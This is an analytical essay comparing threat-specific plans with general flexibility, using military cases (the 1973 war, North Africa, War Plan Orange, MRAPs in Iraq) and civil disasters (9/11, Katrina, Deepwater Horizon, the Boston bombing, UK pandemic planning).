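Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. Israeli planners had assumed at least 48 hours' warning, enough to call up the reservists who made up most of the army, but intelligence officers confirmed the attack only that morning.

Egypt had a very specific plan for its troops to cross the Suez Canal, advance 8 to 16 kilometres and dig in, according to The National Interest's *What the Arab-Israeli War of 1973 Can Teach Us Today*. Infantry with anti-tank weapons would wear down the Israeli counter-attacks while anti-aircraft missiles protected them from air attack. Egyptian units had struggled to improvise in earlier wars, so commanders gave every squad and platoon scripted orders and rehearsed the whole operation.

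Israeli commanders expected to stop any crossing of the Suez Canal with tanks and aircraft, which had won the 1967 war, and had neglected the infantry and artillery that would normally support the tanks. The division guarding the canal began with about 290 tanks and lost the use of roughly two-thirds of them within a day.

Israeli intelligence knew about the Sagger, a Soviet anti-tank missile that its operator steered with a joystick through a thin wire, but was surprised by how many the Egyptian infantry had. The missile flew at only about 120 metres per second, so it took some 25 seconds to cover its maximum range of three kilometres. Israeli crews learned to use that time. Someone watched for the launch and called a warning, and the tanks moved. The crews also fired at the launch point, because an operator who ducked was likely to miss. Units passed the method on to each other while the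 fighting continued.

Marcus finds this case particularly compelling. In Finkel's account, the army's informal culture and the initiative of individual units mattered most, and tank commanders changed their tactics fairly quickly even though they lacked a variety of weapons. This is good evidence for the value of independent junior commanders, but it is harder to reconcile with the rest of the theory, in which varied weapons are supposed to help make recovery possible.

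The Israeli air force had threat-specific plans for destroying the missile batteries in both Egypt and Syria. On 7 October its commanders broke off the Egyptian operation after the opening stage, because Syrian tanks were breaking through on the Golan Heights. They sent the aircraft against the Syrian batteries instead, with out-of-date information about where the mobile launchers were. Israel lost six Phantom jets and did little damage. Its aircraft gained substantial freedom to operate over the Egyptian front only after ground troops crossed the canal on the night of 15 October and began overrunning missile sites on the far bank.

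That crossing was bold and partly improvised, but it also relied on specific preparation. Israeli engineers had built bridging equipment before the war. Ariel Sharon, who led the crossing, had earlier commanded the southern front and prepared a crossing point there, with a deliberately thin section in the earth bank. Flexible officers put the equipment and the crossing point to use after the war started badly, but they could hardly have built them in a week.

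Egypt's detailed plan also worked well for the situation it covered, and made up for its army's weakness at improvising. Egyptian troops crossed the canal, held their ground and defeated the main Israeli counter-attack on 8 October. On 14 October, under pressure to help Syria, Egyptian commanders departed from the plan and sent their tanks forward, beyond much of their missile cover. Egypt lost about 250 tanks, while Israel lost a few dozen.

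The historian George Gawrych is less complimentary about Israeli flexibility. He argues that the victory of 1967 became a burden for Israel's military leaders, who were so attached to its lessons that they could not recognise a rapidly changing situation, much less adapt to it. His view and Finkel's are compatible if the rigidity was mostly among senior commanders and the flexibility mostly among tank crews. In that case, calling an army flexible means little without specifying which part of it is.

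### The British army in the desert

In North Africa, German commanders used tanks to lure British armour towards concealed anti-tank guns. The most feared was the 88-millimetre gun, originally designed to shoot down aircraft. During Operation Battleaxe in June 1941, the British lost about 90 tanks in three days.

The British army also had an anti-aircraft gun that could have served against tanks, the powerful 3.7-inch, but seldom used it that way. The gun was heavier and harder to move than the German 88, its sights did not suit the task, and commanders wanted it to protect bases from bombers. Unlike the British, the German army had prepared its crews and commanders to switch roles, and its crews had already fired the 88 at ground targets in Spain and France.

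Most British tanks had a similar problem. Their main gun fired solid shot, which could pierce armour but did little harm to a dug-in gun crew, and the army had not issued them explosive shells. Artillery could have dealt with the German guns, but British tank, infantry and artillery units were poor at working together.

The British won decisively at El Alamein in November 1942, seventeen months after Battleaxe. By then they had better anti-tank guns, American tanks that fired explosive shells, many more of both than the Germans had, and a new commander who insisted on closer coordination. Finkel plausibly attributes the slow recovery to an inflexible army, but it is hard to tell how much of the success came from learning and how much from supplies.

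### War Plan Orange

The best military example of a successful specific plan is probably War Plan Orange, the US Navy's plan for a war with Japan. Planners worked on it from the early 1900s until the Second World War approached. They expected Japan to seize the Philippines and Guam. The American fleet would then fight its way west across the Pacific, and a blockade would force Japan to surrender.

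Edward S. Miller's history *War Plan Orange* describes long disputes between officers who wanted to send the fleet straight to Manila and others who preferred to capture islands along the way as bases. The cautious group had largely won by the mid-1930s. The National Interest's *Does WWII Provide a Blueprint for America to Fight WWIII Against China?*, which draws on Miller, compares the process to grinding sausage.

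Because planners repeatedly studied a war in the Pacific, they had to plan for its distances. A 1922 treaty barred the United States from fortifying its islands in the western Pacific, and Pearl Harbor was the only place beyond the American mainland that could repair the Navy's largest ships. The Navy therefore worked on refuelling at sea, floating dry docks and bases it could carry with it. The Marine Corps, which would have to capture islands, developed methods for landing on a defended beach, wrote them into a manual in 1934 and practised them in annual exercises. Students at the Naval War College fought Japan in more than a hundred campaign games.

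Much of this held up in the war. From late 1943 American forces advanced through the Gilbert, Marshall and Mariana islands, returned to the Philippines and blockaded Japan. This was close to an outline one planner had drawn up in 1911.

The Pacific war differed from Orange in more ways than Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, later suggested. He said that only kamikaze attacks, in which Japanese pilots deliberately crashed into ships, had caught the Navy off guard, a claim The National Interest considers too simple. Orange planners expected a great battle between battleships, but aircraft carriers decided the war at sea. They did not plan for the long campaign in the Solomon Islands. Before the war, the Navy expected its submarines to follow rules that protected merchant crews. It dropped those rules within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor, and submarines went on to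 sink more than half of the Japanese merchant shipping lost in the war. Orange also assumed a war between only two countries. Once war with Germany looked likely, American leaders replaced it with a plan that put Germany first.

The garrison in the Philippines did worst. Under War Plan Orange, it was to withdraw to the Bataan peninsula and hold out until the fleet arrived, though many planners privately doubted the fleet could arrive in time. In 1941 General Douglas MacArthur adopted a more ambitious plan to fight at the beaches, and his staff positioned supplies to support it. He returned to Orange two weeks after the Japanese attack, but it was too late to move enough food to Bataan. His troops were on half rations by early January and surrendered on 9 April 1942. Either plan might have failed, but switching between them left much of the troops' food outside Bataan.

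Kamikaze attacks were the closest this war came to a threat nobody had considered, and the Navy met them largely with general-purpose capabilities. It put more fighters on its carriers and stationed radar-equipped destroyers far from the fleet to give warning. These measures reduced the damage but did not end it. Nearly 5,000 American sailors died off Okinawa in 1945, many of them in kamikaze attacks.

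Some of the work on Orange proved useful well beyond Japan. The US Army based its landing manual largely on the Navy's, so methods that officers had developed for Pacific islands also helped American troops land in North Africa and France. In the earlier worked comparison's terms, this specific plan had unusually high transfer. One reason may be that the planners spent much of their time on distance, supply and landing troops, which are problems in other campaigns too, and relatively little on details unique to Japan.

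### Roadside bombs in Iraq

After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States had the world's largest defence budget and forces that had just defeated the Iraqi army in weeks. But its main patrol vehicle, the Humvee, had a flat bottom close to the ground, which made it very vulnerable to bombs buried in the road. *Defense Acquisitions* (Sullivan 2009), a GAO director's testimony to Congress, reports that as of July 2008 improvised bombs had caused about 75% of casualties in combat operations in Iraq and Afghanistan.

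Rhodesia and South Africa had already developed a remedy in the 1960s and 1970s, vehicles with V-shaped hulls that deflect a blast outwards. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Marine Corps Implementation of the Urgent Universal Needs Process* (2008) found that the Pentagon knew about both the threat and the vehicles years before the invasion. A 1994 Army review of operations in Somalia had called the Humvee a death trap if it hit an anti-tank mine, even with an extra armour kit. In May 2001 an Army official ended an effort to buy a small number of mine-protected vehicles.

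The Inspector General's account of what followed shows where the time went. MRAP stands for "mine-resistant, ambush-protected", the American name for these vehicles.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2003 | Marines in Iraq request mine-resistant vehicles for engineers; 27 arrive from October 2004 |
| February 2005 | Marine commanders make an urgent request for 1,169 MRAPs for general use |
| June 2005 | The head of the Marine Corps decides to replace every Humvee in Iraq with an armoured version |
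| August 2005 | Officials stop work on the MRAP request without putting it to the council that could approve it |
| May and July 2006 | Commanders in Iraq ask for 185 MRAPs, then 1,000 more |
| November 2006 | The Pentagon awards the first contracts for these requests |
| May 2007 | Defense Secretary Robert Gates makes MRAPs the Pentagon's first purchasing priority |
| November 2008 | The total shipped reaches 12,073 |

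The first contracts came 21 months after the large request, but once Gates had intervened, the Pentagon fielded more than 10,000 vehicles within 18 months, according to the Institute for National Strategic Studies, a Pentagon research centre. American industry could adapt quickly, but only after officials had decided what they wanted. It also had a head start, because nine potential suppliers had answered a Marine Corps enquiry in December 2004. The Americans were relying on specific preparation that other countries had done for their own wars.

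A preference for generally useful equipment seems to have contributed to the delay. Officials reviewing the 2005 request discussed whether such heavy vehicles suited an expeditionary force and whether they would be useful only in Iraq. In January 2008, Franz Gayl, a science adviser to the Marine Corps, wrote that the command responsible for equipment had treated MRAPs as an expensive obstacle to its plans for lighter, more mobile vehicles, according to the Honolulu Advertiser. He thought that buying them in large numbers from 2005 could have prevented hundreds of deaths and injuries. More than 3,200 American troops had died in action in Iraq by January 2008.

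Money was probably not the obstacle. Some officers believed Congress would not pay for both MRAPs and better-armoured Humvees, but a speaker quoted in the Congressional Record (2007) could not recall Congress refusing any wartime request.

The officials had a better defence than this account suggests, because most attacks in 2005 came from the side and the armoured Humvee protected reasonably well against those. General Dennis Hejlik, who signed the February request, later told the Inspector General that he had been anticipating the enemy's next move and had expected the vehicles in two to five years. The Inspector General replied that his request plainly described the need as urgent. The enemy's next move came in the summer of 2006, when insurgents responded to the better armour by placing more bombs under vehicles.

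The number of lives the MRAPs saved is also disputed. The Inspector General reports that a Marine was four to five times less likely to be killed or injured in an MRAP than in an armoured Humvee. However, Rohlfs and Sullivan (2013), two economists, found that replacing medium-armoured vehicles with heavy ones such as MRAPs did not appreciably reduce deaths. But medium armour saved one life for every seven vehicles in infantry units, at a cost of $1 million to $2 million per life, according to their figures in Inside Defense's *MRAP Money*. The MRAP programme office objected to their data, and other analysts published a rebuttal.

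Both findings could be right. An MRAP might protect its passengers much better against a given bomb and still not lower a unit's total deaths, if commanders sent it down more dangerous roads or insurgents built bigger bombs. The largest official claim, a military estimate that MRAPs had saved as many as 40,000 lives, looks unreliable. A senior Pentagon official told USA Today that it was too high (*Pentagon lowers the estimate of lives saved by MRAPs*). The programme had cost $45 billion by then.

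The vehicles had other drawbacks. *Of IEDs and MRAPs* (2007), a briefing written while the Pentagon was rushing to buy them, warned that troops might put protecting themselves ahead of their mission, and that the long-term value of such heavy vehicles was doubtful. Even if MRAPs were worth buying for Iraq, the Marine Corps had reason to worry about being left with thousands of them afterwards. A cheaper precaution would have been to buy a few dozen before 2003, test them and agree on a design. Commanders could then have ordered more without starting from scratch.

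### When the opponent chooses the threat

Opponents look for weak points in a defense, which is a strong reason for generality that does not apply to natural hazards such as river floods. Insurgents in Iraq, for example, moved their bombs from the roadside to the road. Davis expects opponents in general to adapt this way, and argues that if the United States merely keeps the forces it has, adversaries will find ways to defeat them or work around them.

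The earlier worked comparison can show how strong this effect is. Suppose an opponent can see whether the defender has bought the specific plan or generic capacity, and chooses the attack that will do the most damage. Suppose also that the named attack and an alternative would each do 100 units of damage to an unprepared defender. If the defender has bought the specific plan, the opponent chooses the alternative and inflicts 90, because the plan removes only 10% of other losses. Generic capacity removes 40% of any loss, so either attack would inflict 60. The probability *p* no longer affects the result, because the opponent decides which attack will come.

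The specific plan is still better if it closes off the best attack and the next-best would do less than about two-thirds as much harm. An alternative that would do *D* units of damage to an unprepared defender does 0.9*D* against the specific plan, which is less than 60 as long as *D* is below about 67. Side armour on the Humvee did not meet this condition, since a bomb underneath could be just as deadly. Bases and sea routes are different, because an opponent can't easily replace them. Japan could change its tactics but not its location or its need for imported oil, which may be why the geographical parts of War Plan Orange lasted better than the parts about battle.

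An opponent also has to notice the preparation and have time to react. Both have been easy in Ukraine. After jamming became common on both sides, Russian and then Ukrainian units began flying attack drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jammers cannot affect. A defender in that position gains more from being able to develop the next countermeasure quickly than from any single one.

### How far to trust the comparison

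Finkel chose his cases knowing how they ended, which makes it easy to find flexibility in the armies that recovered. If a researcher who didn't know the outcomes had picked the four most flexible armies out of seven, the chance of naming exactly the four successes by luck would be 1 in 35, or about 3%, so a perfect match would be fairly impressive. The same match is weaker evidence when the researcher knows the outcomes and can look for flexibility in doctrine, organisation, command or learning. The cases also overlap, since two of the successes are German and the other two come from the same army, in which Finkel was an officer, and the same three weeks.

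Marcus complains instead that the book needed more cases of counter-insurgency. The only one is the Soviet war in Afghanistan, although American, British and Israeli forces had all recently struggled to adapt to such wars. Iraq would have been a useful test, because the American army encouraged initiative in its junior officers and still took years to adjust.

War Plan Orange is subject to the same selection bias, because it is famous for preceding an American victory. Japan's navy also spent decades planning for one opponent. It intended to weaken the American fleet with submarines and aircraft as it crossed the Pacific, then destroy it in a single great battle. That battle never came in the form the planners wanted, and preparing for it left Japan with too few escorts for its merchant ships. Long study of a single enemy can therefore lead to success or failure. The United States had much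 greater industrial output, which let it replace ships and aircraft while it corrected its mistakes.

Time and wealth could explain several of Finkel's cases too. France had about six weeks in 1940, and a more flexible French army might still have run out of time. Britain had the sea between itself and the German army, and supplies from American factories. Israel received a large American airlift from 14 October 1973, though its tank crews had already changed their tactics by then. The Soviet Union is the best evidence against this explanation. It had nine years in Afghanistan and far greater resources than its opponents, yet Finkel judges that it failed to recover. He blames rigid doctrine and a command system that gave soldiers little freedom to act on what they had learned.

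## Four civil disasters that departed from the plan

Civil emergency services rarely face an opponent who adapts to them, and official inquiries often reconstruct their work hour by hour. Four American disasters between 2001 and 2013 departed from the plans to very different degrees. For each, it helps to ask what officials had planned, how the event differed, which preparations were still useful and what was missing.

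### New York, September 2001

New York had prepared both for large emergencies in general and for another evacuation of the World Trade Center. After a truck bomb exploded beneath the towers in 1993, the Port Authority, which owned them, installed battery-powered lights in the stairwells and held regular fire drills. The city later built a $13 million emergency operations centre, with room for 68 agencies, on the 23rd floor of 7 World Trade Center, just north of the towers.

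The first airliner hit the World Trade Center at 8:46 a.m. on 11 September 2001, and both towers had fallen 102 minutes later. In *Adaptive Resilience Emerges From 9/11 and the 15-Years Following*, Pfeifer recalls that he was the first fire chief on the scene and was still setting up his command when the second aircraft struck.

The fire drills seem to have helped people evacuate, although nobody had designed them for an attack by airliners. According to the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry, most people who were able to leave the towers did so in under an hour, compared with more than four hours in 1993. The city lost its operations centre, another piece of generic capacity, because it had put the centre beside a known terrorist target. Staff abandoned the centre that morning, and the building collapsed in the late afternoon.

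Disaster researchers nevertheless thought the city coped well. The SSRC's *Strength of a City* says that the attack went beyond even the worst-case plans, yet officials kept managing the response without interruption. That verdict is generous for the first hours, since the 9/11 Commission found that the police and fire departments were not prepared to coordinate in a major incident. Some firefighters in the north tower never heard the order to leave, and 343 firefighters died that day.

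The rebuilding of the operations centre is better evidence of resilience. Kendra and Wachtendorf describe it in *Creativity in Emergency Response to the World Trade Center Disaster*, drawing on the work of colleagues at the Disaster Research Center who reached the city within two days and spent more than 750 hours observing the response. Officials moved through several temporary sites, with help from a mobile communications van, before settling on Pier 92, a cruise-ship pier they had already reserved for a bioterrorism exercise on 12 September. They filled it with computers, telephones and desks, and invited many more agencies than they had dealt with before.

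Some of what they set up there was new. The old centre had owned mapping equipment, but the streets around the site had changed so much that even New Yorkers got lost. Students, professors, city staff and employees of a software company therefore started a mapping operation, with a customer service desk and later an online queue for requests. Officials also had to create a new pass system, since the fire had destroyed the visitor badges and there would have been too few anyway. The first badges, issued from 15 September, were printed on paper and anyone could copy them. Later ones were plastic, with a photograph and codes for the areas the holder could enter.

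The largest improvisation was an evacuation by boat. The authorities had stopped the trains and closed the bridges and tunnels, so people who fled south reached the harbour and could go no further. According to Smithsonian Magazine, a Coast Guard lieutenant, Michael Day, radioed for all available boats. Ferries, tugs, tour boats and private craft responded. The University of Delaware's *On 9/11, America's Dunkirk* gives a figure of half a million people evacuated in nine hours, while Spilman's *Catastrophe In The Heart Of The Sea* gives 300,000 to 500,000 in about ten. One tour company moved about 30,000 people on six boats, and one of its executives said nobody had coordinated the effort.

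It is unclear how much of this was unplanned. One Coast Guard officer told Kendra and Wachtendorf that the evacuation was ad hoc, but another called it an extension of the agency's existing plan for a ferry accident with thousands of passengers. If the second officer was right, a threat-specific plan transferred to a very different event. Either way, the crews were doing familiar work in a harbour they knew, with their own boats, and the far shore was undamaged. The Coast Guard's main contribution was to let inspectors at the dock decide how many passengers a boat could safely carry beyond its certified limit.

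Improvisation also caused problems. One supervisor of building contractors received about 20 passes but needed more workers to finish a job. He sent 20 people in, had one of them collect the passes, and used the same passes to bring in 19 more at a time. This sped up the work but got around a limit that officials had set for safety and security. In another case, health officials wanted lorry-washing equipment immediately, while the construction department wanted time to design a version that would work in winter. A plan agreed beforehand might have prevented this conflict.

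The city's preparations for a biological attack proved useful that autumn, when someone sent anthrax through the post. The introduction to Rotanz (2002), a talk by one of the city's planners, credits his work on disease monitoring and medicine distribution with enabling the city to handle the letters. This is plausible because distributing medicines requires advance preparation, though an introduction is bound to be flattering.

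### New Orleans, August 2005

Hurricane Katrina was hardly a surprise. In September 1998 Hurricane Georges turned away from New Orleans at the last moment, and Louisiana officials began asking what would have happened if it had hit the city. *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the Senate Homeland Security Committee's report on Katrina, describes what followed. In August 2000 the state asked FEMA for money to write a plan and got no reply. A contractor began gathering information in late 2001, but the project kept stopping, partly because FEMA had moved staff to homeland security after the attacks of 11 September.

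FEMA finally paid for an exercise in 2004. Over eight days in July, more than 300 people from federal, state and local agencies worked through the fictional Hurricane Pam, a slow category 3 storm that flooded all of New Orleans. In the scenario, 67,000 people died, 200,000 to 300,000 needed evacuation after landfall, and emergency crews were themselves victims. Planners normally write a plan and then test it with an exercise, but this team had too little time. They used the exercise to write the plan instead, and had a 120-page draft by 6 August.

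Katrina made landfall on 29 August 2005. Two days earlier, FEMA staff had told colleagues in a briefing that the real storm would be worse than Pam. The flood was very similar to the one in the Pam scenario, but far fewer people died. The Institute of Medicine's *Hospital-Based Emergency Care* (2007) gives 1,326 deaths across the region, about 2% of the scenario's death toll.

The toll was lower partly because most people had left. State officials had used lessons from Pam and earlier storms to revise their contraflow plan, under which police reverse the inbound lanes of motorways so that every lane carries traffic out. More than 1.2 million people evacuated in the 48 hours before landfall, according to the House Select Committee's *A Failure of Initiative*. Rescuers also used an idea from the exercise, taking people off roofs to the nearest high ground, from which others would move them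 to medical staging areas. Responders used two of the three staging areas the planners had chosen.

The second half of the rescue plan failed because there was little transport from the high ground. Rescuers left people on patches of dry land without food or water, some for days. Everyone involved had known about this problem. FEMA published an estimate in 2002 that about 100,000 people in the area had no transport of their own. At a workshop in July 2005, planners agreed to have 600 buses and 1,200 drivers ready 50 hours before landfall, but they also reported that transport planning was less than 10% complete. The city had reserved buses but had not found enough qualified drivers. The contractor delivered a draft transport plan on 27 August, and no level of government ever arranged the buses.

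Even 600 buses might have been too few. With 50 seats each, they could have carried 30,000 people at a time, so moving 100,000 would have taken four trips on roads that were partly under water. A FEMA transport official had suggested 5,000 buses a day. But 600 would still have made a great difference to the people waiting on the motorway bridges.

#### Was the plan bad, or did it lack support?

Some of the failures were faults in the plan itself. In April 2004 FEMA judged the proposed exercise too expensive, so the state dropped six subjects, including evacuation before landfall. Witnesses defended leaving it out, saying other studies had already covered it. The planners foresaw the need to evacuate hospitals surrounded by water but did not work out how to do it. The draft included colour-coded diagrams of loading docks showing where to put traffic cones and rubbish bins, but did not name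 the hospitals or airports that responders would use.

The missing buses were a different kind of failure, because planners had already identified how many were needed and by when. A more detailed plan would not have provided drivers or signed contracts. The plan also had very little funding. A follow-up session planned for September 2004 was delayed because FEMA could not find $15,000 for travel, and the Senate committee thought Louisiana should have considered paying for the travel itself.

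Officials also disagreed about whether the plan bound anyone. Some state and parish officials regarded it as a contract. Walter Maestri, the emergency director of Jefferson Parish, expected federal help after 48 to 72 hours, but told the House Select Committee that substantial relief took 11 days. The president of the company that ran the exercise said the plan was only a guide, which state and local officials were supposed to turn into their own detailed plans. A FEMA official complained that the state had promised to do this in six areas and had made progress in one.

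In other cases, officials had the authority to act but did not use it in time. The House committee judged that the governor and the mayor had adequate warning 56 hours before Katrina's landfall, but they did not order a mandatory evacuation of New Orleans until 19 hours before. The Secretary of Homeland Security never invoked the annex that would have let federal agencies send help without waiting for requests. The annex was also badly written. The committee found that it would have delayed the regular armed forces even if he had invoked it.

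New Orleans is therefore poor evidence for general plans over specific ones. The federal government also had an all-hazards plan, the 600-page National Response Plan, and the White House admitted in its report on the lessons of Katrina that this plan "came up short". According to WUTC's *White House Report* (2006), the White House blamed inexperienced managers and a lack of planning, discipline and leadership, and recommended a 90-day review of the plan. The House committee thought officials at every level had been waiting for a disaster "that fit their plans". That is a fair criticism of the national plan, but it makes little sense for Pam, because Katrina did fit Pam and most of the preparation was unfinished.

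### The Gulf of Mexico, 2010, and "fantasy documents"

On 20 April 2010 a blowout destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig off Louisiana and killed 11 workers. Oil flowed from BP's well, about 1,500 metres below the surface, for 87 days. The US government later estimated the total at 4.9 million barrels, but a federal court found that it was lower.

The federal regulator had approved BP's regional spill plan, which was nearly 600 pages long. The company listed walruses and seals among the animals at risk, though neither lives in the Gulf. A scientist it named as a wildlife expert had died several years earlier. The national commission that President Obama appointed to investigate the spill found that other large oil companies had almost identical plans, three of which also mentioned walruses.

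A more serious problem was that BP overstated how much oil it could recover. It had planned for a worst case of 250,000 barrels a day, about four times the highest official estimate of the actual flow, so the spill was within the size it claimed to be ready for. It stated that its contractors could recover nearly 500,000 barrels a day, but skimming vessels collected roughly 150,000 barrels in the whole 87 days, about 3% of the oil.

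BP had calculated the figure under federal rules, which allowed companies to add up the pumping rates of their skimmers and count 20% of the total. But a skimmer recovers oil only where it meets a thick enough slick, and the oil had spread thinly over a huge area. A regulator could have spotted the problem in 2009, because the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, had noted in *Coping With an Oiled Sea* (1990) that responders had seldom recovered more than 10% to 15% of a large spill.

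In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke calls such plans "fantasy documents". His examples include plans to clean up oil in open water, to evacuate Long Island after a nuclear accident and to protect Americans in a nuclear war. Organisations write them for events that nobody knows how to control. Their main audience is regulators, politicians and the public, and their purpose is to show that someone competent is in charge. As Kendra and Wachtendorf summarise the argument, a plan makes uncertainty about a hazard look manageable.

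Clarke also describes how planners make such documents persuasive by likening the unfamiliar event to one that people understand. Civil defence officials, for example, treated evacuation before a nuclear war as a larger version of evacuation before a hurricane. They assumed high transfer between the two without having measured it. All-hazards planners make the same kind of assumption whenever they extend a general annex to a hazard nobody has experienced.

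Any plan can look like a fantasy once it has failed, so the label is useful only if an auditor can apply it beforehand. BP's spill plan suggests some tests: whether anyone has ever achieved the stated result, whether the people named in the plan know they are in it, and whether the plan would look different if no regulator were going to read it. BP's plan fails the first two. The Pam draft was incomplete but not a fantasy, because the people who would carry it out had helped to write it and knew where it fell short.

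Fantasy documents can do harm even when nobody consults them. If officials have promised that everything will go according to plan, departing from it looks like an admission of failure. Kendra and Wachtendorf think this is why emergency managers praise flexibility in general but often see it as a fault during a response.

Some general preparation did carry over to the Gulf. Federal law already put the Coast Guard in charge of major spills, and the Coast Guard set up a joint command that grew to more than 45,000 people. But Louisiana officials were used to hurricanes, in which the states lead and the federal government supports them. That experience made cooperation on the spill harder, because many of them resented taking orders from the Coast Guard and the company responsible for the spill.

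The commission found that BP had no tested way to stop a deep-water blowout except by drilling a relief well, which takes months. Engineers tried a steel dome, which clogged with ice-like crystals, and then pumped heavy mud into the well, which also failed. They closed the well on 15 July with a capping stack. Although they were among the best-equipped engineers in the world, they had to improvise, and closing the well took twelve weeks. Oil companies later built capping equipment and kept it ready, adding the threat-specific element they had lacked.

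### Boston, April 2013

Two bombs exploded near the finish line of the Boston Marathon at 2:49 p.m. on 15 April 2013, about 12 seconds apart. They killed three people and injured 264. Ambulances took the most badly hurt to hospital within roughly half an hour, and everyone who reached hospital alive survived.

Boston's medical planners had long treated the marathon as an annual mass-casualty event with a known date. They expected to treat exhaustion and dehydration, not amputations, but doctors, nurses and ambulances were already waiting near the finish line. The city had also run two 24-hour Urban Shield exercises, in 2011 and 2012, that simulated several emergencies in different places.

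*Why Was Boston Strong?* (2014), by Herman Leonard and colleagues at Harvard, gives much of the credit for the response to habits of joint command. Senior police, fire, medical and National Guard officials already knew each other from exercises, Fourth of July celebrations and parades for the city's sports teams. After the explosions, they soon found each other and set up a joint command in a nearby hotel without first arguing about who was in charge. This fits the finding that varied practice helped pilots with a new combination of familiar problems, although the study relied largely on interviews and had no comparison city.

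Coordination was much worse among rank-and-file officers. When police found the bombers in Watertown four days later, officers from many agencies rushed to the scene on their own initiative. Nobody had clear command of them, and some fired from positions that endangered their colleagues. Most of these officers had not practised working together, although their chiefs had.

Boston also lacked purpose-made tourniquets, which are cheap and which military medics had carried for years because of the bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan. David King and colleagues (2015), in *Tourniquet Use at the Boston Marathon Bombing*, counted 29 patients whose limbs were bleeding dangerously at the scene. Rescuers applied 27 tourniquets, all improvised. The patients survived, but the surgeons thought it unwise to rely on belts and rubber tubing again.

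The timing helped as well. Hospitals had fewer operations scheduled because it was a public holiday, and the bombs went off close to the afternoon change of shift, when two sets of staff were on hand. Boston also has an unusually large number of major trauma centres within a short drive of the finish line.

A Rhode Island nightclub fire ten years earlier gives some idea of how much such circumstances matter. It killed 100 people and sent 273 to hospital, about as many as were hurt in Boston. The nearest hospital had 359 beds and received 82 patients. Hospitals had little contact with each other, and four of them separately arranged ten helicopter transfers in the first few hours. The response used every air ambulance in New England, according to the Institute of Medicine. Burns need different treatment from blast injuries, and Boston had ten more years of federal preparedness money, so the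 comparison does not isolate the effect of practice. Still, the fire suggests that an event of Boston's size would have been much harder to handle in many other places.

### Comparing the four

The disasters differed so much in scale that a simple ranking of the responses would be misleading.

| | Warning | Deaths | People moved or injured | What remained usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | None | About 2,750 | 300,000 to 500,000 evacuated by boat | Most of the city and its harbour |
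| New Orleans | At least 56 hours | 1,326 across the region | 1.2 million left before landfall | Little of the flooded city |
| Gulf of Mexico | None, but 87 days to respond | 11 | More than 45,000 people in the response | The coast, but no way to reach the leak quickly |
| Boston | None | 3 | 264 injured | Almost everything |

New Orleans had by far the most accurate scenario but arguably the worst response, which is strong evidence that predicting an event correctly is not enough. Boston shows that well-practised general arrangements can be enough for an event of moderate size when every hospital is still working. It is little evidence of how well those arrangements would work if the city had lost its roads, power and half its police.

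Improvisation worked best where people could put existing resources to a new use. New York had hundreds of boats and experienced crews, so it needed only a radio call and some relaxed rules. New Orleans had buses, but drivers had not signed up, and the water soon cut off the roads. In the Gulf, the essential device did not exist in usable form, so engineers had to build it while the oil flowed. Planners can check in advance whether each item in a plan is already nearby and whether anyone has agreed to supply it.

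In a 2003 survey that the Institute of Medicine cites, 97% of American hospitals had a plan for natural disasters and 77% had one for explosions, but only 46% had an agreement with another hospital to take their patients in a disaster. Such an agreement commits the other hospital to help, though it doesn't guarantee that beds will be free.

Like the military examples, these cases are famous partly because of how they ended. Governments do not convene national commissions to investigate weak plans that were never needed. The other oil companies' plans were about as bad as BP's, but their wells did not blow out that spring, so an account based only on disasters would leave those plans out. It would also leave out sound plans that kept an incident small enough to be forgotten.

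The four cases aren't independent. All are American and fall within twelve years, and officials in Boston were using command procedures and grants that the federal government had introduced after 2001. Some of Boston's success may therefore come from lessons learned from the earlier failures rather than from any advantage of general preparation.

Hindsight also affects the inquiries, because investigators who know the outcome can pick out the one accurate warning from among many. The criticism of planning for New Orleans largely holds even so. According to the House Select Committee, FEMA had chosen 25 catastrophes for detailed planning in order of risk and had put a hurricane in New Orleans first. DHS included a storm modelled on the same threat among its fifteen planning scenarios. New York's planners are harder to blame for not expecting an attack with airliners, but they can still fairly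 be criticised for where they put their operations centre.

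## COVID-19 as a comparison between countries

Each of the four American disasters tested one set of plans once. In the COVID-19 pandemic, nearly every government faced the same new virus within about three months, after preparing in quite different ways. Researchers can therefore compare the results, although countries also differed in wealth, population age, geography and luck.

Britain is the best-documented case of a threat-specific plan that did not fit the emergency that occurred. *Module 1* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, drew on more than 200 witness statements and concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Heather Hallett, a former judge, chairs the inquiry.

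### Britain's influenza strategy

The Department of Health published Britain's only pandemic strategy in November 2011, and Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland adopted it too. Officials wrote it for influenza but believed they could adapt it to other respiratory diseases, a belief described to the inquiry as "ready for flu, ready for anything". They were in effect assuming that much of the preparation for influenza would also work for those other diseases.

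The planners assumed that half the population would fall ill and that 2.5% of those people would die if no treatment worked. For a population of 67 million, that means about 837,500 deaths. Their stated aim was to cope with 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths within 15 weeks, perhaps half of them in three weeks.

The government's reasonable worst-case scenarios contained similar figures. Only two of these scenarios covered human infectious disease, and their 2019 versions differed greatly.

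| Scenario (2019) | Deaths | Other casualties |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza pandemic | 820,000 | 32.8 million |
| Any other emerging infectious disease | 200 | 2,000 |

By June 2023, the official count of UK deaths involving COVID-19 was about 226,000. That was over 1,000 times the planning figure for a new disease but little more than a quarter of the one for influenza, although lockdowns and vaccines kept the toll down. Britain had planned for a larger pandemic, so the surprise was mainly the type of disease rather than the number of deaths.

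The smaller scenario came from the 2002–03 outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus disease that killed 774 people worldwide. The department's expert advisers had warned that they could not estimate how likely or how severe a new disease might be, but officials treated SARS as the model for every new disease. Officials also claimed repeatedly in risk assessments that the department had a national plan for SARS. When Hallett asked for it, she received only interim plans that two health agencies had written mainly for their own use. She was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed, and if it had not, this would be an extreme case of a fantasy document.

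The planners' most important assumption was that nobody could stop the virus from spreading, or even slow it enough to gain much time. They therefore expected healthy people to live normally for as long as possible and relied on voluntary compliance with health advice. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the inquiry that this was a worse error than planning for influenza rather than a coronavirus.

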